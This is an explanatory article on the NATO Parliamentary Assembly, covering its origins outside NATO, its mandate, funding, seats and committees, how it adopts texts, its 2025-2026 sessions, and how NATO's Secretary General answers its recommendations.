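# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly: structure, mandate and role in NATO technology policy

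## What the Assembly is and why it stands outside NATO

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly is a body of 281 legislators from the parliaments of the 32 countries in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of North American and European states. It dates from 1955 and has a small secretariat in Brussels. Its members debate security questions, write reports and vote on recommendations to governments. Despite its name, the Assembly is not part of NATO. The Assembly's *Annual Presidential Report 2024* (2024) describes it as independent from the alliance and as a link between NATO and its citizens.

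### NATO and its Council

NATO rests on the *North Atlantic Treaty*, which twelve governments signed in Washington in 1949. Under Article 5, the parties agree to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each then takes whatever action it considers necessary, which may include armed force. Article 9 sets up a Council on which every party has a seat and allows it to create the subsidiary bodies it needs.

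The North Atlantic Council, usually called "the Council", is the alliance's principal political decision-making body and heads a network of committees, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*. Ambassadors represent their governments on the Council, and ministers or heads of government do so at the larger meetings. NATO's Secretary General, the alliance's chief official, chairs it. Members consult until they reach a decision they can all accept, without voting, and every committee below the Council follows the same rule of consensus.

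Legislators have no seat in NATO's structure. Article 2 of the treaty commits the parties to strengthening their "free institutions", and Article 11 leaves ratification to each country's constitutional processes, which involve national parliaments. NATO defines its decisions as the collective will of its sovereign member states. A parliament therefore acts through its own government, which negotiates in Brussels knowing that parliament can withhold money or refuse to ratify.

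Other postwar organisations gave legislators a role. The European Coal and Steel Community, for example, had an assembly that could review the executive's work and dismiss the executive. Senator Charles Mathias's *The History of the North Atlantic Assembly* (1986) reprinted a 1962 paper in which John A. Matthews compared these bodies with NATO. Matthews thought the drafters of the North Atlantic Treaty had probably considered and rejected an assembly in 1948, but he cited no document showing this.

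### A conference of parliamentarians

The pressure for an assembly came from legislators and private campaigners. In a speech in North Carolina in November 1951, US senator Guy Gillette called for a "North Atlantic Assembly" where elected members could work on common problems. Gillette had also sponsored a Senate resolution inviting the Atlantic democracies to discuss a federal union, and Matthews traces the assembly proposal to the much more ambitious movement for such a union. Most supporters soon asked for less, and resolutions over the next few years generally proposed an advisory body within NATO. Norway's representative put one such proposal on the Council's agenda, and it then went to a working committee.

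That committee did not produce an assembly, and parliamentarians began to organise themselves. In May 1954 fifty members of the Canadian Parliament, from all four major parties, formed an association to study NATO and to meet legislators from the other member countries. Their leader, Wishart Robertson, the Speaker of the Canadian Senate, wrote to his counterparts across the alliance asking them to form similar groups.

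The first conference met in July 1955 at the Palais de Chaillot in Paris, then NATO's headquarters. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's online timeline lists 158 parliamentarians from 15 countries and dates the meeting to 18–21 July. Matthews reports 190 legislators and a meeting one day longer. The delegates were cautious and made no statements of substance, but they asked for regular meetings arranged through the Council and set up a committee to prepare the next conference. Only six Americans attended, all from the House of Representatives.

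The second conference, held in November 1956 during the Suez and Hungarian crises, was bolder. It adopted resolutions on the Soviet use of force in Hungary, on consultation among the allies and on the training of scientists, and it raised the possibility of paying for future conferences out of NATO funds. A year later the delegates adopted permanent rules, which did not require unanimity, and a budget of £40,000.

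The Assembly began as the NATO Parliamentarians' Conference. At the twelfth conference, in 1966, the delegates agreed unanimously to rename it the North Atlantic Assembly, and it has been the NATO Parliamentary Assembly since 1999.

### The bid for official status

The Assembly's change of name in 1966 accompanied a campaign for the allied governments to recognise it as the alliance's official consultative body. The campaign's supporters had a model in the Western European Union, a smaller defence pact with an official parliamentary assembly.

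The idea was already a decade old. In 1956 Geoffrey de Freitas, a British MP whom the Assembly counts among its founders, asked his government to propose a consultative assembly of NATO legislators. According to Hansard's *NATO countries consultative assembly*, the government replied that the Foreign Secretary had instead suggested to the Council a single assembly for all forms of European and Atlantic co-operation. In November 1962 the parliamentarians appointed a special subcommittee to study how their conference might become an Atlantic Assembly, according to *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (2009). When asked in the Commons a few weeks later about an American proposal to give the conference official status, the Prime Minister said that nobody had made an official proposal (Hansard, 1962).

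British ministers were sympathetic to the campaign, but their answers to Parliament over the next few years show that it stalled over the need for allied agreement. In July 1966 George Thomson, a Foreign Office minister, said that the government helped to fund the conference and took careful note of its recommendations, although the conference had "no official standing" (Hansard, 1966). By February 1967 the conference had formally recommended that it become an official Atlantic Assembly, and the Council was considering the matter. Thomson told the MP John Peel that Britain agreed with the objective, but that the whole alliance would have to consent (Hansard, 1967). Fred Mulley, another minister, gave Peel much the same answer in December 1968 (Hansard, 1968).

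Peel tried again in February 1970. Thomson said he did not doubt the matter's importance, but official status needed the unanimous approval of 15 allies and "that unanimity is not a prospect" (Hansard, 1970). He saw no point in a British initiative. No minister said in any of these answers which governments objected. Not all legislators were in favour either. Hugh Jenkins, speaking from Thomson's side of the House, said that Peel by no means spoke for the members there.

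Accounts differ somewhat on what official status would have legally required. The ministers spoke of unanimous approval by the Council, and the Council's power under Article 9 to set up subsidiary bodies might have been enough. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NATO Parliamentary Assembly* (2016) says that formal recognition would mean amending the treaty, which not all governments or parliaments support. In practice the difference is small, since each ally would have a veto either way.

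The Assembly's unofficial status, which kept it outside NATO's structure, also meant that British ministers did not choose Britain's delegates. When an MP asked in December 1968 for the names of the members whom the government had appointed, Mulley replied that there were none. The Assembly was "an unofficial body", he said, so the Speaker and the Lord Chancellor chose the delegation after consulting the parties (Hansard, 1968).

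### The arrangements of 1968 and the Ottawa Declaration

In late 1967, with the larger question still unresolved, the Assembly sent the Council more modest proposals for closer co-operation between the two bodies. Foreign ministers discussed them at the Council meeting that ended on 14 December, which also approved the Harmel Report on the alliance's future tasks. In their communiqué (NATO, 1967), the ministers authorised the Secretary General to study ways to bring about this co-operation and return with suggestions.

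The Council agreed on a set of measures on 24 May 1968. A month later, Mulley told the Commons that it was now best to wait and see how they worked out (Hansard, 1968). NATO (2024) singles out one measure, under which the Secretary General would respond to every recommendation and resolution that the Assembly adopted in a plenary vote. The Secretary General had already been speaking at the Assembly's sessions, although its timeline dates those speeches from this period. Matthews mentions one in 1957, and a U.S. Senate report on the 1965 conference describes an address by Manlio Brosio, who then held the office. The replies were therefore the more important gain. They gave the legislators an answer from NATO's chief official, though not a promise that any government would do as they asked.

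Also in 1968, the Assembly followed NATO from Paris to Brussels after France left the alliance's military structure. In 1974 the Belgian Parliament granted it a special legal status.

NATO's *Declaration on Atlantic Relations* (1974), known as the Ottawa Declaration, is the closest the allies have come to recognising the Assembly in a joint declaration of policy. It marked the treaty's 25th anniversary, and the heads of government signed it in Brussels that June. Paragraph 13 recognises that the alliance's cohesion has found expression in "the free exchange of views among the elected representatives of the peoples", and declares support for stronger links among parliamentarians. It does not name the Assembly or give it any function. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this an indirect endorsement, which seems right.

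The relationship has rested on custom ever since. David Hobbs, who served as the Assembly's Secretary General, told Canadian legislators that it had been "built up by precedent", in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He added that colleagues from assemblies with a treaty-bound relationship to their organisations had envied it, though he was describing his own institution. A future NATO Secretary General or Council could drop the practice of replying to the Assembly, since no treaty requires it, but the practice is now more than half a century old.

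### Central and Eastern Europe, and the break with Russia

Because the Assembly was independent, it could choose its own partners, and it did so quickly at the end of the Cold War. One of its sub-committees visited Budapest in 1988 at the invitation of the Hungarian National Assembly, while Hungary still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. In July 1989 a delegation of 19 parliamentarians spent five days in Moscow and met the Soviet prime minister and defence minister. At its London session in 1990 the Assembly created the status of associate delegation for parliaments from outside NATO.

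The same year, Congressman Charlie Rose and Senator Bill Roth started what are now called the Rose-Roth seminars to support the region's new parliaments. The first took place in Lithuania in 1991, while Soviet troops were still in the country. NATO says these early ties made its own later dialogue with the region's governments much easier. Countries that hoped to join the alliance also used the Assembly to build support, because parliaments have to ratify each accession.

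The 1997 NATO-Russia Founding Act gave the Assembly the task of expanding its dialogue with the Russian parliament, and the NATO-Ukraine Charter did the same for the Ukrainian parliament. A joint committee with the Russians followed in 2002. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Assembly withdrew the Russian parliament's associate membership, abolished the committee and ended regular relations. It strengthened its ties with the Ukrainian parliament, and in 2024 it gave Ukraine's delegation the new status of "NATO Candidate" and enlarged it from 8 to 12 members.

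### The mandate, and the powers the Assembly lacks

Since no treaty defines the Assembly's purpose, the Assembly has defined it in its own rules. Article 2 of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) begins with its role as a link between the NATO authorities and the national parliaments. The article goes on to list the aims:

- to promote a feeling of Atlantic solidarity in the legislatures
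- to strengthen the control that national parliaments have over defence and security policy
- to make the alliance better known to the public
- to further the alliance's aims and values, in particular democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law

As the word "national" in the second aim indicates, the Assembly does not claim to oversee NATO itself but tries to help members of 32 parliaments better oversee their own governments, which have a say in the Council. Article 1 keeps the roles apart by barring any member of a government from serving as a delegate.

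Unlike an ordinary parliament, the Assembly does not vote on NATO's budget, has no control over who holds office in NATO, and cannot make law for it. The Council sets the ceiling for the civil budget, which covers the running of NATO's headquarters, and a committee of government representatives works out the details. For 2025 that committee recommended €483.3 million (NATO, 2024). The Council also reviews and approves the military budget every year (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Member governments choose the Secretary General by consensus, and the Assembly elects only its own officers. Its recommendations do not bind the Council or any government.

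The Assembly's members hold power through their national parliaments, which vote on defence spending, ratify the accession of new allies and, in some countries, decide whether troops may go abroad. A delegate persuaded of something at a session can act on it at home, but only as a member of a national parliament, not on the Assembly's behalf.

### Who pays

Most of the Assembly's money comes from the parliaments or governments of the member countries, which divide the contributions by the same formula they use for NATO's civil budget. *NATO's direct funding arrangements*, a paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the formula for NATO's common budgets as based on gross national income and several other factors. Those other factors clearly matter a lot, because the United States and Germany pay equal shares although the American economy is several times larger.

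The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's budget for 2023 was €4,486,225, according to the accounts in its 2024 report. The United States and Germany each contributed €723,712, or 16.3 per cent of the national contributions. Britain paid €499,568, France €464,543 and Montenegro €1,290. In 1956 the parliamentarians had hoped to live on NATO funds, but NATO's subsidy was only €58,333, a little over one per cent of the total. The Assembly's budget is less than a hundredth of the civil budget recommended for NATO in 2025.

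About three quarters of the Assembly's spending in 2023 went on staff. The budget covers the secretariat's operating costs, while each national delegation pays for its own members to take part. The Treasurer, an elected parliamentarian, drafts the budget. The Assembly adopts it without needing NATO's approval, but NATO's board of auditors checks the accounts afterwards.

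## How the Assembly is organised and how it adopts a text

### Seats and delegations

The Assembly divides its 281 seats among national delegations, with larger countries getting more. The United States has the most, with 36. France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom have 18 each, and seven of the smallest allies, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Montenegro, have three each. These national figures come from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's rules of May 2021, when there were 269 seats. Finland and Sweden, which have since joined NATO, account for the other 12.

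This scale gives small countries more seats relative to their population. Iceland has one delegate for roughly every 130,000 inhabitants, compared with one for more than nine million in the United States. The United States and Canada together hold 48 seats, about a sixth of the total, so the European delegations could easily outvote them.

Each parliament chooses its delegates by its own procedure, but the delegation must reflect the balance of parties in that parliament. Otherwise a governing majority could fill every seat, and the Assembly would mostly repeat what governments already tell each other in the Council. In Germany, for example, the lower house, the Bundestag, fills 12 of the 18 seats, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, fills six. The nine Bundestag members who attended the October 2025 session in Ljubljana came from all five parliamentary groups, from the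 far-right AfD to the Left party, according to the delegation's account, the Deutscher Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026).

The ban on ministers has a similar purpose, since a minister would be judging policies that their own government had agreed to in the Council. In practice the ban seems to apply only to members of national governments. Germany's two Bundesrat delegates in Ljubljana were a minister from Hesse and a senator from Bremen, where "senator" is the title of a state minister.

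Delegates must sit in their national parliament. Those who lose their seats may stay on until their parliament names a successor, but for no more than six months after the election. Each delegate can have an alternate, who may vote in the delegate's place.

### Delegations without a vote

About 355 delegates take part in the Assembly's work, including those from its 22 partners. Three of these partners have NATO candidate status. The names of the categories have changed since 2021, but that year's rules set out what outsiders may do.

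Members of associate delegations can speak in committee and in the plenary, the sitting of the whole Assembly. They can propose texts and amendments but cannot vote. They can also act as rapporteurs, the legislators who present reports to a committee. In Ljubljana, Yehor Cherniev, a legislator from Ukraine, which then had an associate delegation, presented a draft report on his country's democracy in wartime.

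The European Parliament sends ten delegates and has two seats on each committee. Its delegates may speak and propose texts but cannot vote or move amendments, so they have less say over wording than the Ukrainian delegates. Observers from other parliaments may speak in committee if the chairperson allows it.

The Assembly needs a three-quarters majority in its Standing Committee, and then the approval of the plenary, to admit an associate delegation or withdraw its status.

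### The governing bodies

The Standing Committee governs the Assembly. The head of each member delegation normally has one vote on it, so Iceland has as many votes as the United States. But larger contributors have more votes on decisions that would cost the delegations more than the approved budget. Under the 2021 rules, the United States had six votes on such decisions and most of the smaller countries had two.

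The committee sets the dates and places of sessions, examines the draft budget and approves the subjects the other committees want to study. It also appoints the Assembly's Secretary General, for two years at a time and ten years at most.

Between its meetings, a smaller body called the Bureau takes over. It consists of the President, five Vice-Presidents and the Treasurer, and it can change the year's subjects or respond to sudden events. The Vice-Presidents must all be of different nationalities, and at least one of the seven members must come from Canada or the United States. The rules also let the head of the American delegation attend, a right no other country has.

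The Assembly elects its President by secret ballot at its annual session in autumn. The term lasts a year, and the President can be re-elected once. The President chairs the plenary, makes the final decisions on procedure and represents the Assembly to governments and NATO. PA Times Media's *Boyle to lead NATO Assembly* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the members elected Brendan Boyle, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania who had chaired the Political Committee. The previous President was Marcos Perestrello of Portugal.

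The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's home page lists Benedetta Berti as Secretary General. She heads the International Secretariat, which runs the administration and does most of the research for the committees. A report carries the name of a rapporteur, who is politically responsible for it, but the staff do much of the work behind it. Staff can also stay longer than rapporteurs, who must give up the post after three consecutive years.

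### Committees and sub-committees

The Assembly has five committees and eight sub-committees. The table shows what each committee discussed in Ljubljana, going by the German delegation's account.

| Committee | Sub-committees | Subjects in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Transatlantic Relations; NATO Partnerships | The Western Balkans; peace terms for Ukraine; ties between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
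| Defence and Security | Future Security and Defence Capabilities; Transatlantic Defence and Security Cooperation | NATO's future strategy towards Russia; co-operation in the Indo-Pacific; Russia's supporters in the war |
| Economics and Security | Transatlantic Economic Relations; Transition and Development | Trade and sanctions; the arms industry; the economy of the Black Sea region |
| Democracy and Security | Resilience and Civil Security | The cyber security of elections; Chinese disinformation; women, peace and security |
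| Science and Technology | Technology Trends and Security | The use of space; uncrewed warfare; the Arctic |

In 2021 the Political Committee had 58 seats and the Science and Technology Committee had 40. The United States held seven of the Science and Technology seats, and the five next-largest delegations held three each. The two committee totals leave out nine small countries, which have too few delegates to fill a seat on all five committees. These countries may attend all five but can vote in only three or four.

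The committees' subjects overlap a good deal. In Ljubljana the Polish general Piotr Błazeusz spoke about air defence on the eastern flank to both the Political Committee and the Defence and Security Committee. The Standing Committee is supposed to prevent duplication when it approves the year's programme, but a war that affects the work of all five committees must make this difficult.

A few bodies work alongside the committees. The Mediterranean and Middle East Special Group deals with that region and also produces reports, and separate councils handle relations with the Ukrainian and Georgian parliaments.

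### Reports, resolutions and declarations

A report is a study that a committee adopts without a plenary vote. A resolution sets out what the Assembly wants others to do, and it needs a majority first in a committee and then in the plenary.

Only one committee approves each NATO Parliamentary Assembly report. Delegates vote on resolutions as individuals, and their parliaments do not vote on the text. The Assembly's page on its sessions calls both the "collective voice of NATO member parliaments", which overstates the standing of reports and, to a lesser extent, of resolutions.

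The rules provide for five kinds of formal text besides reports:

- A **declaration** expresses the Assembly's view. A member presents it directly to the plenary at the President's request and with the Standing Committee's approval.
- A **resolution** also expresses a view, but it has to pass through a committee. It can address governments, parliaments or international organisations.
- A **recommendation** asks the North Atlantic Council to take a particular action, and the Assembly expects a reply.
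- An **opinion** answers a formal request from the Council or another international organisation.
- An **order** concerns the Assembly's own organisation.

The Assembly's declarations, resolutions and recommendations are collectively called "policy recommendations". In 2025 it adopted eight of them, two declarations and six resolutions.

### From subject to vote

Work on a report or resolution begins about a year before the final vote. At the annual session, the committees elect their rapporteurs and propose subjects for the coming year. The Standing Committee must approve the subjects and may limit how many reports each committee writes.

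Groups of members travel during the year to gather material. The Assembly's list of activities for 2026 includes a visit to Estonia and Finland on innovation and resilience, and another to Madrid and Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, on the security of NATO's southern flank. A secretariat official accompanies each sub-committee visit.

The secretariat sends draft reports to the delegations at least four weeks before the committees meet, and translations at least three weeks before. At the spring session, the committee discusses the draft without voting to adopt it. The rapporteur then revises it and must take account of members' remarks, but "in whatever form they deem appropriate". This gives the rapporteur and the officials who help with the drafting a lot of freedom.

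At the autumn session, the committee debates the revised report and votes on amendments. It can then adopt the report, reject it or take note of it, and the Assembly publishes only the reports that a committee adopts. The committee also considers resolutions at the same session, often from the same rapporteur. In Ljubljana, for instance, the Slovak legislator Tomáš Valášek presented both the Political Committee's report on the Western Balkans and its draft resolution on the region.

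Three delegates from at least three countries can force a vote on an amendment in committee. In the plenary, it takes five delegates from at least three countries. The head of a delegation can also move an amendment on the delegation's behalf. Partner delegations with the right to amend count towards these numbers. Members vote on amendments before they vote on the text, and if two amendments conflict, they vote on the more radical one first.

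A rapporteur's view of a proposed change can matter as much as the formal procedure. When the Canadian senator Rebecca Patterson presented the Defence and Security Committee's report on Russia, an Albanian delegate wanted to add references to China's support for Moscow. Patterson declined but agreed to add a passage on Russian interference in Georgia. The committee then adopted the report unanimously.

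A resolution that passes in committee goes to the plenary, usually within a day or two. If resolutions from different committees contradict each other, the Standing Committee decides what to send on. In the plenary, the rapporteur presents the text, and members can propose further amendments, ask for a separate vote on any paragraph or move to send a matter back to the committee.

The plenary adopts a text by a simple majority of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, and a tie means rejection. Members normally vote by holding up cards, although any ten delegates can insist on a roll call, which records the votes of each delegation. Committees also decide by simple majority.

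This is much easier to meet than the Council's rule of consensus. A resolution can pass even if several entire delegations oppose it, so the Assembly can take positions that the allied governments could not agree on. But the governments can more easily ignore a text that some of their own legislators may have opposed.

### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The Assembly meets in a different country each spring and autumn. In May 2025 it met in Dayton, Ohio, where the plenary adopted the year's two declarations. One of them called the target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence "not an optional requirement" and applied the same principle to any future increase. A month later NATO leaders met in The Hague and agreed to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP, with a further 1.5 per cent for related purposes. The declaration let the Assembly state its position before the summit, whereas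 a resolution that had to wait for the autumn would have come too late.

The Ljubljana session ran from 10 to 13 October 2025, and the committees did most of their work on the 11th and 12th. The Political Committee unanimously approved two draft resolutions, one on the Western Balkans after six amendments and one on Ukraine after eight.

Three more committees each produced a resolution, one on deterrence and defence, one on foreign interference in democracies, and one on transatlantic economic ties. The Deutscher Bundestag reports that these passed, but does not call the votes unanimous. In the debate on foreign interference, the Latvian delegate Līga Kļaviņa doubted the need for a centre for democratic resilience at NATO headquarters. The rapporteur, Dimitrios Kairidis of Greece, defended the idea, and the committee adopted the amended draft. Countries including Canada, France and Germany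 proposed amendments to the economic resolution, some of them to link energy policy more clearly with security.

The sixth resolution, on uncrewed warfare, came from the Science and Technology Committee. The plenary adopted all six.

It did so without the Assembly's largest delegation, because a US federal government shutdown had kept the Americans at home. A British committee chairman, Lord Lancaster, had to present a report by the absent congressman Rick Larsen. The session could still go ahead because the Assembly's rules set no quorum for the plenary. But the 2025 resolutions, especially the one on economic relations between Europe and North America, carry less weight as a transatlantic view than their majorities suggest.

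In 2026 the Assembly held its spring session in Vilnius from 29 May to 1 June and its annual session in Berlin from 20 to 23 November. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte addressed members in Berlin on the last day, according to NATO (2026). Euronews' *Berlin* (2026) led its coverage with the parliamentarians' call for Europe to rearm.

Gazete Vatan's *Kasapoğlu Berlin’deki NATO PA temaslarını değerlendirdi* (2026) reported that Mehmet Kasapoğlu, a Turkish delegate and former minister, said after returning from Berlin that a text adopted there included Turkey's proposals on European defence. Kasapoğlu had an obvious interest in presenting the trip as a success, but his remark suggests that delegates take trouble over the wording of non-binding texts because they can show the changes to voters and party colleagues at home.

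## How recommendations reach the Council and how the Secretary General replies

Recommendations adopted by the plenary go to NATO, and the Secretary General replies in writing a few months later. In its early years, the Assembly could not count on a written reply. A declassified NATO file from March 1964 shows how officials dealt with the Assembly's texts then.

### The file of March 1964

The parliamentarians' ninth conference adopted 22 recommendations in November 1963. Its President, Georg Kliesing, sent them to Dirk Stikker, then NATO's Secretary General, and asked him to submit them to the Council. The member governments also received the texts directly. Kliesing admitted in his letter that "the great number of recommendations adopted each year reduces their impact", but said it was difficult to restrain five committees when NATO was active in so many fields.

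Stikker promised to bring the recommendations to the Council's notice. His staff drafted comments on them, and in March he sent the drafts to the member countries' ambassadors. According to the file, NATO (1964), the Council had to decide whether the comments were suitable and how to pass them on. It had two options, neither of which involved a written reply. Under a procedure it had approved in April 1962, Stikker or senior officials could brief the conference's President and committee chairmen off the record. Alternatively, Stikker could give the alliance's views in his opening speech at the next conference, as had happened in 1962 and 1963.

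The staff liked this informality. They thought the parliamentarians had "acted wisely" in setting aside their bid for official status for the moment, because unofficial contacts made it much easier to keep them informed. Stikker was more concerned about the workload. NATO's specialist divisions had to examine every recommendation that concerned the alliance, and the parliamentarians were thinking of meeting twice a year. He suggested hiring an official to deal with them.

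The staff responded coolly to the five recommendations from the Scientific and Technical Committee. They noted that the one on desalination required no action from the Council or from NATO's own Science Committee, which had shown little interest in the subject. The parliamentarians also wanted the Council to reconsider a plan for an international institute of science and technology, but the staff expected no progress soon and proposed only a report for the Council to note. They wrote that toxic drugs were clearly not NATO's concern. As for air and water pollution, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development already had several committees on water pollution, and the staff thought it unnecessary to urge NATO to co-operate with them.

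Oceanography did slightly better, because NATO had supported research in that field for several years. Even here the staff offered only a report to the Council, "if it helps relations with the Parliamentarians", and no new policy.

Other committees had similar results. The parliamentarians wanted to raise the budget of NATO's information service by about half. A NATO committee had already asked for 10 per cent more for the information programme, and the alliance's Budget Committee agreed to 7.5 per cent. The staff said that the allies had discussed trade with the Soviet bloc at length but had not managed to harmonise their policies. The staff still called the recommendation on this trade "most useful" in helping to create the will to co-operate. NATO's officials had no power over the allied governments, so they could see some value in legislators who put pressure on those governments.

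### From briefings to written comments

Under arrangements introduced in 1968, every text that the plenary adopted received a reply. In 1974 the MP Stan Newens asked whether Britain had accepted Recommendation 22, which the Assembly had approved in Bonn in November 1972. The Defence Secretary, Roy Mason, replied that the Assembly's recommendations "are not presented to individual Governments for acceptance" (Hansard, 1974). He said they went to the Council, which considered them in the context of alliance policy and had sent the Assembly its comments on Recommendation 22 on 29 March 1973.

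The Assembly therefore had an answer within about four months, but Newens still did not know what his own government thought of the recommendation. The Council's comments give one view for all the allies, and a minister can refer to them without saying what position the minister's own country took. This is awkward for the Assembly's members, who have power only over their own governments.

### The Comments on the 2019 texts

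The Secretary General now replies in a document called Comments, which prints each of the year's texts followed by an answer. NATO (2020), dated February 2020, covers the six resolutions that the plenary adopted in London in October 2019. Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, writes in the first person, although the document's title also describes him as chairman of the Council.

Each resolution contains many requests. Stoltenberg answers the resolution as a whole, so he can choose which requests to address. The table gives an example of each main kind of answer.

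| Kind of answer | The Assembly's request | Stoltenberg's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Keep a strong nuclear deterrent and support the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The allies remain committed to both |
| Report of existing work | Develop co-operation with the African Union | Co-operation continues, and the two organisations signed an updated agreement in November 2019 |
| Redirection | Consider partnerships with interested states in sub-Saharan Africa | It is up to those states to approach NATO, and Ghana has shown interest |
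| Silence | Seek more partnerships in Latin America | None |

The endorsements are weak evidence of influence. The resolution on nuclear weapons mostly asked governments to continue existing policies, and Stoltenberg said it "echoes" two declarations by allied leaders. He was more careful about New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The Assembly had encouraged its extension, but Stoltenberg praised the cuts such treaties had achieved without saying whether the two countries should extend this one.

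Resolution 459, on cyber defence, came from the Science and Technology Committee. It called on governments to redouble their efforts on spending, training and information sharing, and to consider making offensive and defensive cyber capabilities available for NATO operations. It also urged them to stay vague about how serious a cyber attack would have to be to count as an armed attack, to identify the attackers when they could, and to adopt a NATO doctrine for cyberspace by the end of 2019.

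Stoltenberg's reply mostly described work already under way and did not mention the doctrine. He listed a new Cyberspace Operations Centre, a guide to possible responses that the allies had agreed in February 2019, and nine allies that had publicly offered their cyber capabilities. He admitted that it was still difficult to fund cyber defence properly and to find enough trained staff. He pointed to the work of the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on international norms, since NATO does not set norms itself.

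This is odd, because the doctrine was ready. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) came out on 29 January 2020, only a month after the Assembly's deadline. But it is hardly a success for the resolution, because the member countries had to approve the doctrine through a military standardisation board and are unlikely to have written and agreed it in the fifteen weeks after the London session. The committee probably knew it was coming and chose the deadline accordingly.

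These replies are from a single year, and later ones are harder to find. The Danish parliament (Folketinget), which published the 2020 document, lists 25 papers about the Assembly from June 2023 to January 2025 in its *NATO's Parlamentariske Forsamling (NPA) alm. del bilag*. No title on the list mentions Comments, although five entries are titled only "internal document". It is therefore uncertain whether Stoltenberg's later replies, or those of his successor Mark Rutte, follow the same pattern.

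### The proposed centre for democracy

The Assembly's most original requests in 2019 concerned democracy within the alliance. Resolution 454 asked governments to consider having a NATO body monitor and report on the democratic credentials of members and candidates, and offer them help with matters such as election security, judicial independence and press freedom. Stoltenberg replied that the United Nations, the OSCE and the Council of Europe (a separate organisation that promotes human rights and democracy) were well placed to do such work.

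The plenary made a milder proposal in Resolution 457, which it adopted on the same day. It asked governments to consider a Democratic Resiliency Coordination Centre within NATO to help members strengthen their democratic institutions. Stoltenberg's reply to this resolution does not mention the centre.

NATO has a clear reason to avoid monitoring its own members, because the Council decides by consensus and the government with the most to fear from a critical report could block the scheme. David Hobbs, then the Assembly's Secretary General, told Canadian legislators that Assembly members sometimes criticised an ally, which "you would not hear very much inside the NATO context" (openparliament.ca).

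The Assembly has since promoted a version closer to the milder proposal. In 2021 it described the centre as a resource that would monitor threats to democracy and assist allies "upon request". It also had a working group to refine the idea and build support.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Selected Documents* lists texts in favour of the centre from 2019 to 2023, including resolutions on corruption and climate change. In 2023 Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies said it would fund a post at the Assembly, partly to promote the proposal. But the Assembly's *NATO Transformation Based on Shared Democratic Values* says that NATO's Vilnius summit that July "did not live up to the Assembly's recommendations" on putting shared democratic values into practice.

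In July 2024 Gerald Connolly, an American congressman who was then the Assembly's President, asked NATO's leaders in person to create the centre. He had written the Assembly's report on the subject five years earlier. The leaders did not agree, and the Assembly's *NATO Washington Summit* (2024) notes that shared democratic values "took little space" in their declaration. Delegates were still arguing about the idea at the Ljubljana session in October 2025.

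The Assembly did get some of the wording it wanted. Resolutions 454 and 457 had both asked for a new version of the Strategic Concept, the document that sets NATO's overall direction, and Resolution 454 called for it to include a stronger commitment to democratic values. Stoltenberg's replies did not take up this request either. But NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept in 2022, and the Assembly has cited the document's commitment to democratic values ever since when arguing for the centre. A request that the Secretary General does not take up may therefore still be met later, though not necessarily because the Assembly made it.

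### Whether NATO should have to answer

When Hobbs appeared before the Canadian defence committee in February 2018, Leona Alleslev, a Canadian MP who chaired her country's NATO parliamentary association, asked how the Assembly's relationship with NATO could become more formal and depend less on goodwill. She said that when the Assembly submitted its recommendations, "there's no real obligation on NATO's part to respond" or to use them (openparliament.ca).

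Hobbs urged caution, saying that defence was a national responsibility and that Canada's armed forces would not consider themselves accountable to legislators from Luxembourg. According to the French record of the House of Commons of Canada, he added that NATO did everything it could to help when the Assembly asked for transparency, but that demands for oversight would meet resistance.

Hobbs also thought the replies were more dependable than Alleslev suggested. He said it was "unthinkable" that the Assembly would not get a formal response (openparliament.ca, 2018). Each reply told the Assembly what NATO thought of a recommendation and what it was doing about it. But Hobbs accepted that NATO could not be obliged to act (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #80 for National Defence*).

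Stoltenberg replied to all six resolutions in the 2020 Comments, which partly supports Hobbs's description. But that description was too generous, because Stoltenberg left several of the requests within those resolutions unanswered. A formal duty to reply would make little difference unless it applied to each request.

### Other ways to reach the allies

Besides making written recommendations, the Assembly's members can question NATO's leaders at its sessions. The Secretary General normally addresses the members twice a year. Geoană (2023), in *Speech by NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană*, told the members in Luxembourg that he had once served in his country's delegation, and then took their questions. Rutte gave his first address as Secretary General by video in November 2024, according to NATO.

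The heads of the delegations also meet the Council every year. The two sides agree on an agenda beforehand, but the legislators raise whatever they consider important, from trade to North Korea. Hobbs said that he could see the "culture shock" when these meetings began, but that the ambassadors had come to welcome the debates because legislators could say things that ambassadors sometimes could not. In February 2018 the meeting was part of a larger visit to Brussels, during which about 120 legislators were due to meet NATO officials responsible for subjects such as intelligence and Afghanistan (openparliament.ca).

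The Assembly reaches NATO's decision-makers most directly through its President's speech at summits. In Washington, Connolly addressed the heads of state and government at a session without partner countries. He and other members of the Bureau also met Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and spoke informally with other leaders.

NATO sometimes asks for the Assembly's views while it is still developing a policy. After a leaders' meeting in London in December 2019, Stoltenberg began a review of the alliance's political role, known as NATO 2030. He consulted allied governments, young leaders and the Assembly, which responded with a declaration in November 2020, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. *2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2022) reports that the Assembly also gave its views throughout the consultations on the new Strategic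 Concept.

In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the British MP who chaired the Assembly's Defence and Security Committee said it had made "a large contribution" to the NATO 2030 strategy adopted in Madrid. He seems to have meant the Strategic Concept, which is what the leaders adopted there. The Assembly took part in both exercises, but this does not show how much it changed the outcome, and the MP was praising his own institution.

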